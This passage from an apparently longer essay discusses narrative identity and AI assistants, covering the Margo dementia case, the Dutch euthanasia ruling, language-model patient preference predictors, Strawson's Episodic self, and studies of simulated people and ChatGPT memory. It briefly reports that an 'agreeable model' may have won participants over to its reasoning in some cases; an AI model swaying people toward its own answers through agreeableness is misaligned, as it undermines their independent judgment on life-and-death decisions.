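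People can also be wrong about what they are refusing. Dresser has long argued that those who write directives often know too little about the conditions they describe, and the younger Margo may never have imagined that dementia could be pleasant. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* adds that the usual description of a happy Margo leaves out the early stage of her disease, when she may have been confused, anxious and afraid. If the younger Margo expected misery, she may have been right about that stage but not about the years that followed.

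### What a patient may still value

Agnieszka Jaworska separates the two parts of Dworkin's threshold, the ability to value things and the ability to act on those values in a complicated world. Alzheimer's often destroys the second ability before the first. A patient in the middle stages may still be devoted to her family, or convinced that people ought to help others, but be too forgetful to plan a visit or follow through on helping someone. Dworkin would say she has lost her autonomy. Jaworska thinks the patient's values still have authority, and that whoever looks after her should do the planning she no longer can.

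Suppose the woman once prized her independence above everything and refused life-prolonging treatment for that reason. She has since stopped caring about independence but still loves her daughters. Jaworska would have the doctors treat her, because something she values now gives her a strong interest in living. She can have that interest without being able to survey her life as a whole. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin goes further and would protect a patient's ability to control her experience through her own choices, even when those choices don't reflect deeper values.

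Firlik's description doesn't show whether Margo meets Jaworska's standard. She might paint because she takes pride in it or because the colours please her. A carer could look for signs of pride, such as whether she is upset when a painting goes badly or wants other people to see it. But a carer who hopes to find such signs could easily see them in almost any behaviour, and any carer could easily miss them in someone who has lost most of her words.

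Jaworska also argues that even a patient who can no longer value anything may have a claim that outweighs the directive. The younger Margo has a serious interest in the integrity of her life story, but a few years of senility can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well. The present Margo's survival is at stake, and she is there to benefit from it. Camp's work on endings suggests a reply for Dworkin. If a story's ending determines what the earlier parts mean, a bad ending can do great damage. But families don't usually let a mother's last illness change what her career or her marriage meant. They treat it as something that happened to her after the part of the story she was telling had ended. Jaworska seems right about most lives, though probably not about someone who had spent their whole life fighting against depending on others.

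On Schechtman's later person-life view, Margo is still the person who signed the directive, so she was not giving orders about a stranger. Other people can also carry on her life. A husband who brings her favourite records and tells the nurses about her years as a teacher keeps her story going when she can't tell it. This doesn't settle whether to give her antibiotics, since he could continue her story either by honouring the directive or by bringing her records for another five years. He can also be wrong about her, and she can no longer correct him.

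### The Dutch case

Dutch courts have decided a similar case, about euthanasia. Since 2002, Dutch law has allowed doctors to perform euthanasia on a patient who can no longer express their wishes, if the patient requested it in writing while still able to understand the decision. The patient must also be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement.

A woman who learned in 2012 that she had Alzheimer's signed such a request, with a separate clause about dementia. She wrote that she did not want to live in a home for old people with dementia. In January 2015 she revised the clause to say that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time was right. In March 2016 she moved into a nursing home with severe dementia. She often said there that she wanted to die, but at other times that things were not bad enough yet. The doctor responsible for her concluded that she was suffering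 unbearably and could no longer understand what euthanasia meant. In April the doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman, who was 74, began to get up during the final injection, and her family held her while the doctor finished.

Prosecutors charged the doctor. A court in The Hague cleared her in 2019, and on 21 April 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld that decision. It ruled that doctors may act on a written euthanasia request from a patient with advanced dementia if the patient made it specifically for a time when they could no longer express their will. Doctors may look beyond the literal words to other evidence of what the patient intended. They must also watch for speech or behaviour that shows the patient's condition is not the one they had in mind.

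The woman's request was hard to interpret because she had written that she would choose the moment. This left the last decision to her later self, and the disease took away her ability to make it. One could treat "not bad enough yet" as that decision, made as well as she still could. The courts instead accepted the doctor's interpretation that she had also meant her request to apply once she could no longer judge, and they treated her later remarks mainly as evidence about that request. Jaworska would have asked whether those remarks expressed something she still valued. If they did, they would count in their own right.

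The ruling is closer to Dworkin's view than to Dresser's, but it lends little support to letting Margo die. Dutch doctors may end a patient's life only when she is suffering unbearably, and Margo is cheerful. The case does show how much depends on interpretation even when a patient has thought about her illness and, unlike most people, written down her wishes and revised them.

### Predicting what the patient would have chosen

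*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a language model to help with patients who left no usable instructions. Its example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted tube feeding to continue. Other researchers had already suggested using surveys of the general population to predict a patient's wishes from age, sex and similar facts. Critics replied that this does not respect the patient's autonomy, because it relies on what other people want.

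To build the personalized patient preference predictor, or P4, developers would fine-tune an ordinary language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts so that its output comes to resemble them. The texts would be the patient's own, such as emails, blog and social media posts, and transcripts of conversations with doctors. The developers could add answers to questionnaires about treatment, or choices from games designed to reveal how a person weighs one good against another. After the patient loses capacity, relatives could contribute what they know. The developers could train the model more times on medical records than on a shopping history, to give the records more influence.

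Doctors or relatives would then ask the model which treatment the patient would prefer, how the patient would want others to reach the decision (for instance, how much say the family should have), and how strong and certain these preferences are. Ideally, patients would agree to all this in advance and could exclude material, such as decade-old posts that no longer reflect their values.

Many critics doubt that such a model could stand in for the patient. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that a correct prediction would not be enough, since a guess can be right by luck. They say that respecting people's autonomy means understanding and applying the reasoning behind their preferences, which requires a "rich relational and narrative experience of the person". They add that only another autonomous agent can fully do this. They also fear that the model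 would use the patient's phrasing while giving the answer most common in its general training data, and that relatives would find the model very hard to overrule.

The objection can be put in terms of authorship. The younger Margo's directive gets part of its authority from her having decided to sign it. Even an accurate prediction that she would have signed is not a decision she made. Earp and colleagues can accept this, because substituted judgment has never required authorship. A son may report that his father refused ventilation last month without knowing why, and nobody thinks he has failed to respect his father. Patients themselves often can't explain their preferences.

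*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a long reply to critics, adds that a model could give reasons for people to check. It might cite a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live as a friend's father did after a stroke, unable to communicate. The email would be good evidence, but it would persuade because the man wrote it, and his relatives could read it themselves.

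In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues against fine-tuning a model on a patient's papers to predict their wishes. If the papers contain clear evidence of those wishes, people should read it themselves, because fine-tuning discards information about when the patient said something, to whom, and whether it was a joke. If the papers don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from the general population, in the patient's style. Marchegiani suggests a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word with their date and context.

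The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since many small remarks might together reveal a preference that no single remark expresses. But the search tool has a clear advantage for anyone who cares about the patient's story, because it shows only sentences the patient wrote. Its developers would still need to prevent it from selecting sentences that favor one side.

Earp and colleagues have also given the P4 a more ambitious aim, which is to identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if the patient would have said something different. For example, someone with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an injection that would have served everything else they cared about. This is sensible medicine, but training the model then requires someone to answer Schechtman's characterization question and decide which wishes belong to the patient's deeper values and which were only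 fears.

### How well the predictions do

By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a prototype of the P4. Researchers have tested several relatives of it.

| Test | What the system used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starke, Jox and colleagues, 2025 | Survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland | Up to 70.6% accuracy on whether a person would want resuscitation |
| Cheng | GPT-4 with a few of each patient's earlier choices | About 70% accuracy on treatment choices |
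| Sim and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o with preferences that 15 people entered | 86.7% agreement on resuscitation in five scenarios |

Two of the P4's critics ran the first test, which the Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) summarises. They used conventional machine learning, not a language model trained on anyone's writing, and their models predicted people's answers better than the people's partners did. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that accuracy rose from 53 to 64 per cent as the number of sample questions went from five to ten, and then levelled off. Human surrogates get about a third of cases wrong, so a system with 70 per cent accuracy is roughly as good as a relative. Such a system would help a patient who has no relatives, but it would be a weak basis for overruling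 a patient's daughter.

The highest agreement figure needs the most caution. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in Singapore to set up an AI proxy and compare its choices with their own, in scenarios from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. Participants fixed their choices before they saw the proxy's. Even so, Kenny Choo, who led the work, told Asia Research News in *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that high agreement might reflect acquiescence or "simply an agreeable model". In about 12 per cent of cases, participants came round to the proxy's reasoning after it disagreed with their first choice, even though they were well and could still argue back.

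All three tests compare a prediction with what a competent person says about an imagined future, so they can't show what that person will want when the future arrives. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which roughly 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, and warns that a model may capture someone's preferences about a future condition but not the preferences of the future person. The dispute over Margo is about this difference. A perfect P4 trained on everything she wrote before her illness would predict that she would refuse the antibiotics, as she did in her directive, and Dresser would find the prediction no more persuasive than the directive.

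The developers would also have to choose a date at which to stop collecting her writing. Earp and colleagues count it as an advantage that a model could include material from a patient's last weeks or months. But dementia takes years, so those messages may come from someone whose values have already changed. The choice of date therefore decides whether the later Margo has a say or the younger one prevails. Nobody can make that choice by measuring the model's accuracy, because the date also determines which Margo the model is supposed to represent.

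### When the author can no longer revise

Suppose the woman with the savings is now seventy-eight and has dementia. At sixty she told her assistant that if she ever stopped recognising her son, she wanted no treatment to prolong her life. She no longer recognises him, but she hums along to her old band's songs and reaches for the hand of whoever sits beside her. She has pneumonia, and the doctor asks the assistant what she wanted.

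With connectedness-weighting, the answer again depends on the reference self. The assistant favors treatment if it measures connectedness from the woman as she is now, and no treatment if it measures from her as she was when she gave the instruction. The designer has to choose the reference self in advance, because the woman can't.

An assistant that follows Dworkin would present the instruction as her decision and ask the doctor to honour it. Schechtman's 1996 view leads to much the same conclusion, because the story as she last told it is the only one she authored. The assistant may check whether her condition is the one she described, but it should not invent a continuation of her story in which she changes her mind, even if it could imitate her perfectly.

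If the assistant followed Jaworska, it would pay attention to the humming and the hands. If she still values music or company, rather than just finding them soothing, she has a reason to live now that the instruction did not take into account. On the person-life view, the assistant would have plenty to do whatever the doctor decides. It could tell the nurses which songs to play, and tell her son which of them she wrote before he was born.

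Jaworska's approach seems the best for a decision that can't be undone, as long as there is good evidence that the woman still values something. Her old instructions should stand where they conflict with no present interest of hers, as with who should inherit her guitar. In both cases, the assistant should give the doctor her exact words, with their date and what prompted them, describe her present behaviour separately, and label any prediction it adds. Eighteen years earlier, it could have made the doctor's task much easier by also asking her whether she would still want her instructions followed if she seemed happy by then.

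## People who do not see their lives as stories

The woman with the savings could tell the story of her life before her dementia, but some people say they have never had such a story. The best known of them is the British philosopher Galen Strawson. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he reports having "absolutely no sense of my life as a narrative with form", or as a narrative without form. He knows that he has a past and remembers some of it, but it doesn't much interest him. If he is right about himself, an assistant meant to serve its principal's life story would have no story to serve in his case.

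Strawson distinguishes the human being, who lasts from birth to death, from the self, the inner presence that people feel themselves to be. Henry James thought of one of his early books as the work of a rich relation who still let him claim "a shy fourth cousinship". James knew that he had written the book, but he didn't feel like the person who had.

Strawson calls people Diachronic if they naturally experience the self as something that was there in the more distant past and will be there in the more distant future, and Episodic if they don't. He considers himself Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and can still see the water rushing up towards him. He remembers this from the inside, as the person who fell, but has no sense that it happened to the self that now remembers it.

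Neither disposition is absolute. An Episodic person can still feel that an embarrassing memory or the thought of dying is their own. Strawson suspects that the difference is genetic, though he offers no data, and he allows that it may shift with age, health or what someone is doing. Poor memory doesn't explain the Episodic disposition, since the novelist John Updike remembered his life in detail and still persistently felt that he was just beginning. If Strawson is right, an assistant could give an Episodic user a complete archive of their life without making the past feel like theirs.

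### Whether people live by stories, and whether they should

Strawson argues against two claims. The first, which he calls the psychological Narrativity thesis, is that people ordinarily experience their lives as a story, or at least a collection of stories. The second, the ethical Narrativity thesis, is that people need to experience their lives this way to live well or to be full persons. Someone can accept both claims, either one alone, or neither.

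| Do people live by stories? | Should they? | Who thinks so, according to Strawson |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The narrator of Sartre's novel *Nausea*, and perhaps the Stoics |
| No | Yes | Plutarch, and many present-day writers |
| Yes | Yes | Most academics who write on the subject |
| No | No | Strawson |

Strawson argues against the psychological claim with counterexamples. If the claim describes all normal human beings, a few clear exceptions refute it, and he offers himself, along with writers whose books strike him as Episodic, such as Montaigne and Virginia Woolf. Defenders could save the claim by weakening it. Some say that even making coffee involves narrative, because one has to think ahead and do things in the right order. Strawson agrees that everyone does that, but replies that the claim is then trivial.

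The claim that people live by a story is only worth arguing about if it means more than that they plan ahead or feel that they existed last year. Strawson thinks it takes at least form-finding, a tendency to look for large-scale patterns in one's life. Storytelling goes further and fits the life to a recognised kind of story, such as a quest. Many people also revise, altering the facts without noticing. Schechtman's theory, as Strawson reads it, requires people to be Diachronic, form-finding and storytelling, and to revise as little as possible. He says he is not Diachronic and does none of the other three. He admits he is least sure about revision, since nobody catches themselves doing it. But people might also fail to notice that they look for patterns, and Strawson's only evidence about himself is introspection.

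Strawson has several arguments against the ethical claim that a good life requires seeing it as a story. Montaigne was famous for his friendship with Étienne de La Boétie, although he said he had almost no memory. Strawson concludes that a gift for friendship shows in how someone behaves now. Musicians improve through practice sessions they never think about again, and he believes people can mature in the same way. These examples are limited but persuasive, and because the ethical claim is about everyone, a few exceptions are enough to refute it.

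Strawson's argument that storytelling damages self-knowledge is weaker. He cites research from 2002 suggesting that each conscious recall of an event alters the memory, and infers that the more people retell their lives, the further they drift from the truth. Mackenzie and Poltera object that this assumes people could remember their past without interpreting it. Listeners, or an assistant with a dated record, may also correct a story that someone retells often. For a designer, Strawson's most important argument is that these views of life as a story may harm people. The majority view implies that Episodic people are abnormal, and Plutarch's implies that they ought to change. Strawson thinks that people who hear this may become needlessly distressed, or lose touch with what is true of them.

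### A story laid over the facts

Strawson points out that a good biographer could write up almost any life, however disordered, and that dogs and horses can have excellent biographies too. Any unity the biographer finds in a horse's life didn't come from the horse telling a story about it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about the stories people tell about their own lives. If a story can be checked against the facts and corrected, those facts may already unify the life, and even a correct story is then only "a kind of post hoc overlay".

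Rea (2022), in *The Metaphysics of the Narrative Self*, offers a way to answer this. Events have causes and explanations whether or not anyone describes them, so they can be narrated. A narrative adds an interpretation that arranges the events by what matters to somebody. Historians could agree on everything that happened in the three decades after Columbus reached America and still tell different stories, because they care about different things. The interpretation need not be conscious. A radiographer sees a fracture where other people see a smudge, and Rea thinks beliefs and interests can shape people's experience of themselves in a similar way.

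If Rea is right, the facts can rule out some stories and still leave several that fit. The overlay objection then counts against the idea that stories create the links between events, but stories can still help settle what those events mean. The woman's records allow two readings of her band years, and the choice between them depends on her own interests. An assistant with Strawson's records would also find several stories that fit, but Strawson holds none of them. If the assistant picked one anyway, it really would be laying a story over the facts, and the story would reflect the assistant's interests or its designer's.

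### Stories that nobody tells

Schechtman could reply that Strawson has a life story without noticing it. Strawson quotes her strongest claim, that people need an explicit narrative to develop fully as persons. By that standard, he wouldn't fully be a person. But he acknowledges that her book also contains weaker versions, and her considered view allows the story to stay in the background. Strawson imagines a critic telling him that he is as Narrative as anyone and that unconscious stories govern how he thinks of himself. He answers that he thinks this is "just not so" and calls the disagreement a stand-off.

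It is hard to see how this disagreement could be settled, because it depends largely on how little an implicit story can contain. If a background awareness of one's past and plans is enough, Strawson has a story, but hardly more of one than a person making coffee has. If a story needs a direction or a theme, he may well lack one. An assistant could learn from the first kind of story that he has signed a lease, but not which of two conflicting wishes it should follow.

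Schechtman answered Strawson in 2007, according to Mackenzie and Poltera's summary, by distinguishing persons from selves. To be a person, someone must recognise that they continue through time and that their past actions affect their present rights and responsibilities, but they don't have to feel attached to their past. A self-narrative in the narrower sense includes only the experiences that someone still identifies with and cares about, so one person may live through several self-narratives in turn.

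Strawson seems to qualify as a person on these terms, since he accepts that his past has moral relevance for him now, so the revision avoids the embarrassing result that he isn't one. But it also makes the narrative view less useful to an assistant. The assistant could use his narrative as a person to work out which debts he should pay, but to help him choose between two careers, it would need the narrower kind of narrative, which in his case may cover very little. Schechtman adds that a part of the self that seems gone may only be dormant. An assistant should therefore keep an Episodic user's old wishes on file, even if it gives them no authority for now.

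### Elyn Saks

Mackenzie and Poltera think Strawson underestimates what an episodic life would be like. Their evidence is the memoir of Elyn Saks, the professor whose delusions complicated Schechtman's reality constraint. Saks writes that when she was psychotic, "Random moments of time follow one another", with nothing to put them in a sensible order. Every sound, memory and idea seemed equally urgent to her. During one crisis, as a philosophy student, she no longer knew whether she belonged at Oxford or in the psychiatric hospital nearby.

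Mackenzie and Poltera describe this as genuinely episodic experience, and argue from Saks's suffering that people need to integrate their experiences into a self-narrative to flourish. Part of her recovery fits their argument well. She had resisted medication because she believed it undermined her authentic self. She managed better once she accepted her illness as part of who she was and saw the drugs as helping her be the person she wanted to be.

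But in psychosis, Saks lost her grip on reality and her sense of controlling her actions as well as her connection to the past, so we can't tell how much of her suffering came from the missing story. Strawson has lost none of these abilities. Mackenzie and Poltera reply that anyone who can form long-term intentions and carry them out must already connect the present with the past and future. That is a good argument against Strawson's more extreme suggestion, in a later paper, that some Episodic people experience the self as lasting about a second. It doesn't show that he needs a life story, since a person can plan for next month's rent without one. Mackenzie and Poltera themselves deny that people must see their lives as stories.

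They want a looser narrative view than Schechtman's. They read her as expecting a unified story that the person identifies with completely, but they would accept what the philosopher Hilde Lindemann Nelson calls a "hodgepodge of narrative fragments". Saks could then be both a patient and a scholar without making either part of her life explain the other. This view describes most people more realistically, and would stop an assistant from explaining away every conflict it finds. But the fragments may support different decisions, and the view gives no way to rank them. The versions of the narrative view that fit the most people seem to give an assistant the least guidance.

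Strawson later conceded that there may be a link between being Episodic and depression or dissociation. He added that for someone naturally Episodic, a stronger sense of continuity might be the sign of dissociation. In either case, an assistant should consider whether a user has always felt this way. If a man says for the first time that his past no longer seems to belong to him, he may be describing an illness.

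### Measuring stories and well-being

Strawson thinks that defenders of life stories generalise from their own experience, and he can fairly be accused of doing the same. Psychologists have tried to avoid this problem by collecting stories from many people and rating their coherence. In this research, a coherent story makes clear when things happened, how they led to one another and what they meant to the teller.

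Vanderveren, Bogaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Narrative Coherence of Turning Point Memories*, asked 333 Belgians aged 18 to 30 to write about one experience that had changed their life or the kind of person they were, and to fill in questionnaires about their well-being and identity. After adjustment for whether the experience was good or bad, the coherence of a person's story had almost no relation to their well-being (a correlation of 0.01). People with more coherent stories reported slightly less confusion about their identity, but the correlation of −0.15 accounts for only about 2 per cent of the differences between people in that confusion.

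Vanderveren and colleagues cite several earlier studies with more favourable results, in which people with more coherent life stories were more satisfied and less depressed. In one study of single memories, the link appeared only when the stories included something about the teller's identity. That can't easily explain the Belgian result, because the Belgian researchers had asked for events that changed who the writers were. But a single written memory might miss a benefit that comes from connecting many events. How coherent people believe their past to be may also matter. *Perceived Autobiographical Coherence Predicts Depressive Symptoms Over Time Through Positive Self–Concept* (2021) reports that this belief predicted later depressive symptoms through how positively people saw themselves.

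The content of a story may matter more than its coherence. The psychologist Jonathan Adler had 47 adults write about their psychotherapy before it began and after each session for 12 weeks. According to *The development of narrative identity in the psychodynamic treatment of avoidant personality*, the writers increasingly portrayed themselves as having some control over their lives, and this change came before their mental health improved. Their stories did not become more coherent. But they were writing about current events in their lives, and such stories may have less room to become coherent than stories about the distant past. *A Comparison of Turning-Point Memories Among US and UK Emerging Adults* (2025) found that people who described something good coming out of something bad tended to feel better after writing. The evidence is correlational, and the British sample was small.

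Even the favourable findings are averages among people who could produce a story when a researcher asked for one. But the ethical claim implies that someone like Strawson would live better if he told his life as a story, and none of these studies tested that.

### People who cannot relive their past

Some people have so little autobiographical memory that they can't mentally relive events at all. In 2015 Daniela Palombo and colleagues described three such adults, aged 40, 49 and 52, and proposed the name severely deficient autobiographical memory. *Some perfectly healthy people can’t remember their own lives* (Jarrett, 2015) reports that all three had jobs and normal memory for facts, but gave far fewer first-person details about their youth than 15 people of similar age and education. They also had trouble imagining future events. According to the University of Toronto's *Living in the third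 person*, they manage daily life with the help of facts they have learned about themselves.

*Fragments of Self* (Salim, Dickson and Collings, 2026) reports the case of a 60-year-old military veteran who had never been able to recall much of his life. After some quarrels with people close to him, he worried that he had dementia. He scored 95 out of 100 on a cognitive test, and his doctors found no problems with his daily functioning. A brain scan showed what was probably an air-gun pellet below his right eye socket, and he had no memory of how it got there. The doctors discussed psychological help, but he declined, saying he would rather understand his condition than change how he lived.

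These cases are few, and adults with successful careers may not be typical of everyone with the condition. Still, they show that people can work and have relationships without vivid memories of the past. They are weaker evidence that people can do without a story, because Strawson denies that being Episodic has anything to do with poor memory, and someone can put together a life story from facts. In *(A)phantasia and severely deficient autobiographical memory* (2018), the physicist Nick Watkins described discovering that he had almost no ability to relive events. MacFarquhar's *Phantasia* (2025) reports that he still has the scrapbooks about space exploration that he made as a boy. He doesn't remember making them, but takes them as evidence that he was happy.

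Watkins, a veteran, learned most of what he knows about his past, including his childhood, from family and friends. This makes an assistant both more useful and more dangerous to him than to most people. If it offered him a neat account of why he joined the army, he would have few memories to check it against.

### Where people expect a story

Cultures differ in how much of a story they expect a person to have. *Life Narratives Are More Other-Centered, More Negative, and Less Coherent in Turkey* (Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas, 2018) compared four groups of 24 students. One group came from the provincial Turkish town of Karabük and one from Istanbul. The other two lived in Frankfurt, one with Turkish family backgrounds and one with German. Each student chose seven important memories and took about 15 minutes to tell a life story that included them.

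The life stories from Turkey were less coherent and included more family events. The researchers also asked the students what normally happens in a life. Students whose answers were closest to their group's shared idea of a normal life tended to tell less coherent stories, which explained part of the difference between groups. Hatiboğlu Altunnar and Habermas suggest that people have less need for a personal story to define who they are where family and social roles already do so.

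Other explanations are possible. The German students' parents had about 13 years of education on average, and the Karabük students' parents about seven. The raters could tell which group a speaker belonged to, and one of them knew what the study was meant to find. The scale also favours a particular kind of life, because a story that shows no development of the teller's personality gets the lowest mark on one of its three parts. A student who explained herself entirely through her duties to her parents might score badly even if she had no doubts about who she was. An assistant that asked her how each event had changed her as a person would also be assuming that a life story should show this kind of development.

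### A career question

Suppose a 46-year-old man asks his assistant whether to apply for a deputy headship or keep teaching woodwork. He has also been a ship's cook and a surveyor, and he says he has never thought of his jobs as leading anywhere. He remembers being ambitious at thirty, but doesn't feel that he was that man.

An assistant built to serve life stories would look for one. It could easily assemble the story of a man who has been moving towards leadership ever since he ran a ship's galley, with the deputy headship as the next chapter. Every fact in the story might be true, so it could satisfy the reality constraint. The story would also assume an ending, which is Camp's complaint about life stories in general. He might like the story and start repeating it, and the assistant would then be advising him based on a story it had made up.

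Connectedness-weighting doesn't need a story, but the assistant has to decide what counts as a connection. By Parfit's definition, memories, intentions and traits connect a man to his younger self whether or not he feels connected. The invented figures below compare weights based on such links in the man's records with weights based on how connected he feels.

| Self | Value of the headship | Value of teaching | Weights from records | Weights from feeling |
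|---|---|---|---|---|
| At thirty | 9 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Now | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| At fifty-five | 7 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The headship scores 6.1 and teaching 4.9 when the weights come from the records, but teaching scores 5.9 and the headship 4.3 when they come from feeling. Strawson would presumably reject the first result, because he says he cares about "how I am now" and that the past matters only through its effects on the present. If the man still has his old ambition, it is already part of what he wants today, and if he has lost it, he has no reason to act on it.

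The future is harder to set aside, because at fifty-five the man will have to live on whatever pension he earns at forty-six. Parfit suggests, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that if a later self is almost another person, leaving him badly off is wrong for the same reason that it is wrong to harm other people. This argument applies even to someone who feels no connection to his later self. The assistant can tell the man how much smaller his pension will be if he stays in the workshop, and ask whether he thinks that is fair to the person who will receive it.

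Most of its other questions can be about the present. It could ask which parts of his week he enjoys, and show him how much of a deputy head's week goes on meetings. It should also remind him of his commitments, such as helping to pay for his daughter's studies. It shouldn't assume that he never wants a long-term plan. Ford Madox Ford recalled that for the novelist Joseph Conrad, any career was "a little sacred". Strawson thinks this attitude didn't come naturally to Conrad and that he learned it, as sailors learn to be neat. The woodwork teacher might want to learn it too, and the assistant can ask him whether he does.

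If he does apply, the interview panel will probably want to hear how his career led him to the job. Listeners think better of people who narrate their memories coherently, according to *I like you better when you are coherent* (2020), so he may need a story for the interview. The assistant can help him write a truthful one and record it as something he prepared for an interview.

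## How an AI obtains a person's story: interviews and ChatGPT's memory

If an assistant shouldn't invent its principal's life story, it has to learn the story from that person. It can interview them, or it can collect what they happen to mention while asking for help with other things. Researchers have tried interviews with more than a thousand people. ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, has a memory that relies mostly on what users mention in passing.

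### Two hours of talk

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations of real people built from interviews with 1,052 adults who together roughly resembled the US population. An AI interviewer talked with each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project and improvising follow-up questions. The script had people tell the story of their lives, from childhood through education, family and major events, and also covered topics such as racism and policing. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

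To simulate each participant, the researchers put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person. They compared the model's answers with the person's own on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. They did the same with a personality test and economic games played for real money. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, participants took all the tests again two weeks later. They repeated 81 per cent of their survey answers. The simulations matched 69 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for random guesses. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the study's main result, a normalised accuracy of 0.85.

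The researchers also tried giving the model other information about each person.

| What the model received | Normalised accuracy on the survey |
|---|---|
| The full interview | 0.85 |
| The interview reduced to bullet points | 0.83 |
| A random fifth of the interview | 0.79 |
| Answers to other survey questions and games (100 people) | 0.76 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.71 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.70 |

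The full interview scored highest, but the results suggest that its story form mattered little. Reducing the interviews to bullet points removed people's own wording and lowered the score by only 0.02. Deleting a random four-fifths of an interview, which would ruin most stories, lowered the score by 0.06. This evidence is not conclusive, because the bullet points may have kept some links between events, such as why someone left a job. Paragraphs that people wrote about themselves scored no higher than four demographic facts, though they were also much shorter than the interviews.

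### Later tests of simulated people

A simulation can score well on such tests with little information about any particular person. Suppose three people rate their jobs 5, 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model that predicts 5 for everyone is off by a third of a point on average, or about 6 per cent of the scale's length. One common measure therefore gives it an accuracy of 94 per cent, even though its predictions don't show which of the three is happiest at work.

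*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measured how well simulations capture differences between people. The researchers gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 survey questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their simulated "twins". The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for simulations given only demographic facts and 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, which was weak but higher than the 0.145 for simulations given only demographic facts.

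These twins were built from questionnaires, and the new studies covered subjects as varied as luxury goods and hiring algorithms, so the result doesn't refute the interview study. But it shows that a long file on a person may add very little beyond a stereotype when the questions are new.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues tested for the same fault with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation of nobody in particular 75 per cent of the time, and with the actual person only 61 per cent. When both the interview and the person's survey answers were added, the simulations agreed with the generic one 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent. People agreed with their own earlier answers 80 per cent of the time. Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations,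 but there is still good evidence that long self-reports carry information about the individual. It is less clear that the life story itself helps, because interviews alone predicted survey answers no better than other survey answers did.

Interviews also did not improve predictions of what people did with money. In the economic games, the interview simulations had an average error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as guessing the group's average for everyone. People who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves but not how that understanding turns into behaviour.

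People can be sincerely wrong about themselves, which is a serious limitation for an assistant that relies on their own accounts of their lives. A man may describe himself as generous although his bank statements show that he rarely gives anything away, and an interview alone wouldn't reveal this.

### Predicting answers without knowing the story

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the interview study the strongest evidence so far that an AI can match a particular person, but notes that the study deliberately measures only a narrow part of such a match. Nobody who knew the participants judged the simulations, and nobody followed the participants for years. Two weeks is long enough to measure how consistently people answer a survey, but too short to observe a change of mind like the Russian nobleman's, which took decades.

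In the revised study, the interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten. For about another four in ten, the model could infer the answer from what the person said. For example, someone who mentions being enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work. For the remaining half, the model presumably relied on what similar people tend to say.

None of this requires knowing what school means to that person. A simulation of the woman with the savings might correctly predict her views on taxes and childcare without any information about whether she gave music up or put it off. Someone can also know a person's story and predict badly. In the Swiss study of resuscitation choices, statistical models were more accurate than people's partners, who surely knew more about their lives. And Strawson, who says he has no life story, could still give a model plenty of facts in the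 interview. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence that a system knows someone's self-narrative.

An assistant could make better use of an interview by keeping the person's words instead of relying on a simulation. If it asks the woman what happened to the band, it gets a dated statement in which she interprets her own past. A follow-up question lets her explain herself, as Schechtman's articulation constraint requires. Her answer would still depend on when the assistant asked. In the sixth year she might have called the band a phase, and in the tenth something she had to put off. The interview script's order, from childhood to major events, also suits some lives better than others.

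### How ChatGPT's memory works

Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of tests. Chatbot companies don't have to arrange interviews, because users tell their chatbots about themselves while asking for other things.

A language model has no information from earlier conversations unless software supplies it. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, ChatGPT's first memory system launched in April 2024. The model could write a short note during a conversation, such as that the user is vegetarian. The software stored the note and added it to the prompt in later conversations. If the user asked for dinner ideas a month later, the model received the note along with the question and could suggest vegetarian meals.

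In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process to ChatGPT, which it calls dreaming, that draws on past chats even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything. The version released in June 2026 combines information from many conversations into a memory that it keeps rewriting. For instance, after a trip, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

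Users can read a summary of ChatGPT's memory and correct it, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details and that the sources listed below an answer may not include everything that shaped it. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention something less often but doesn't delete the chat or file it came from.

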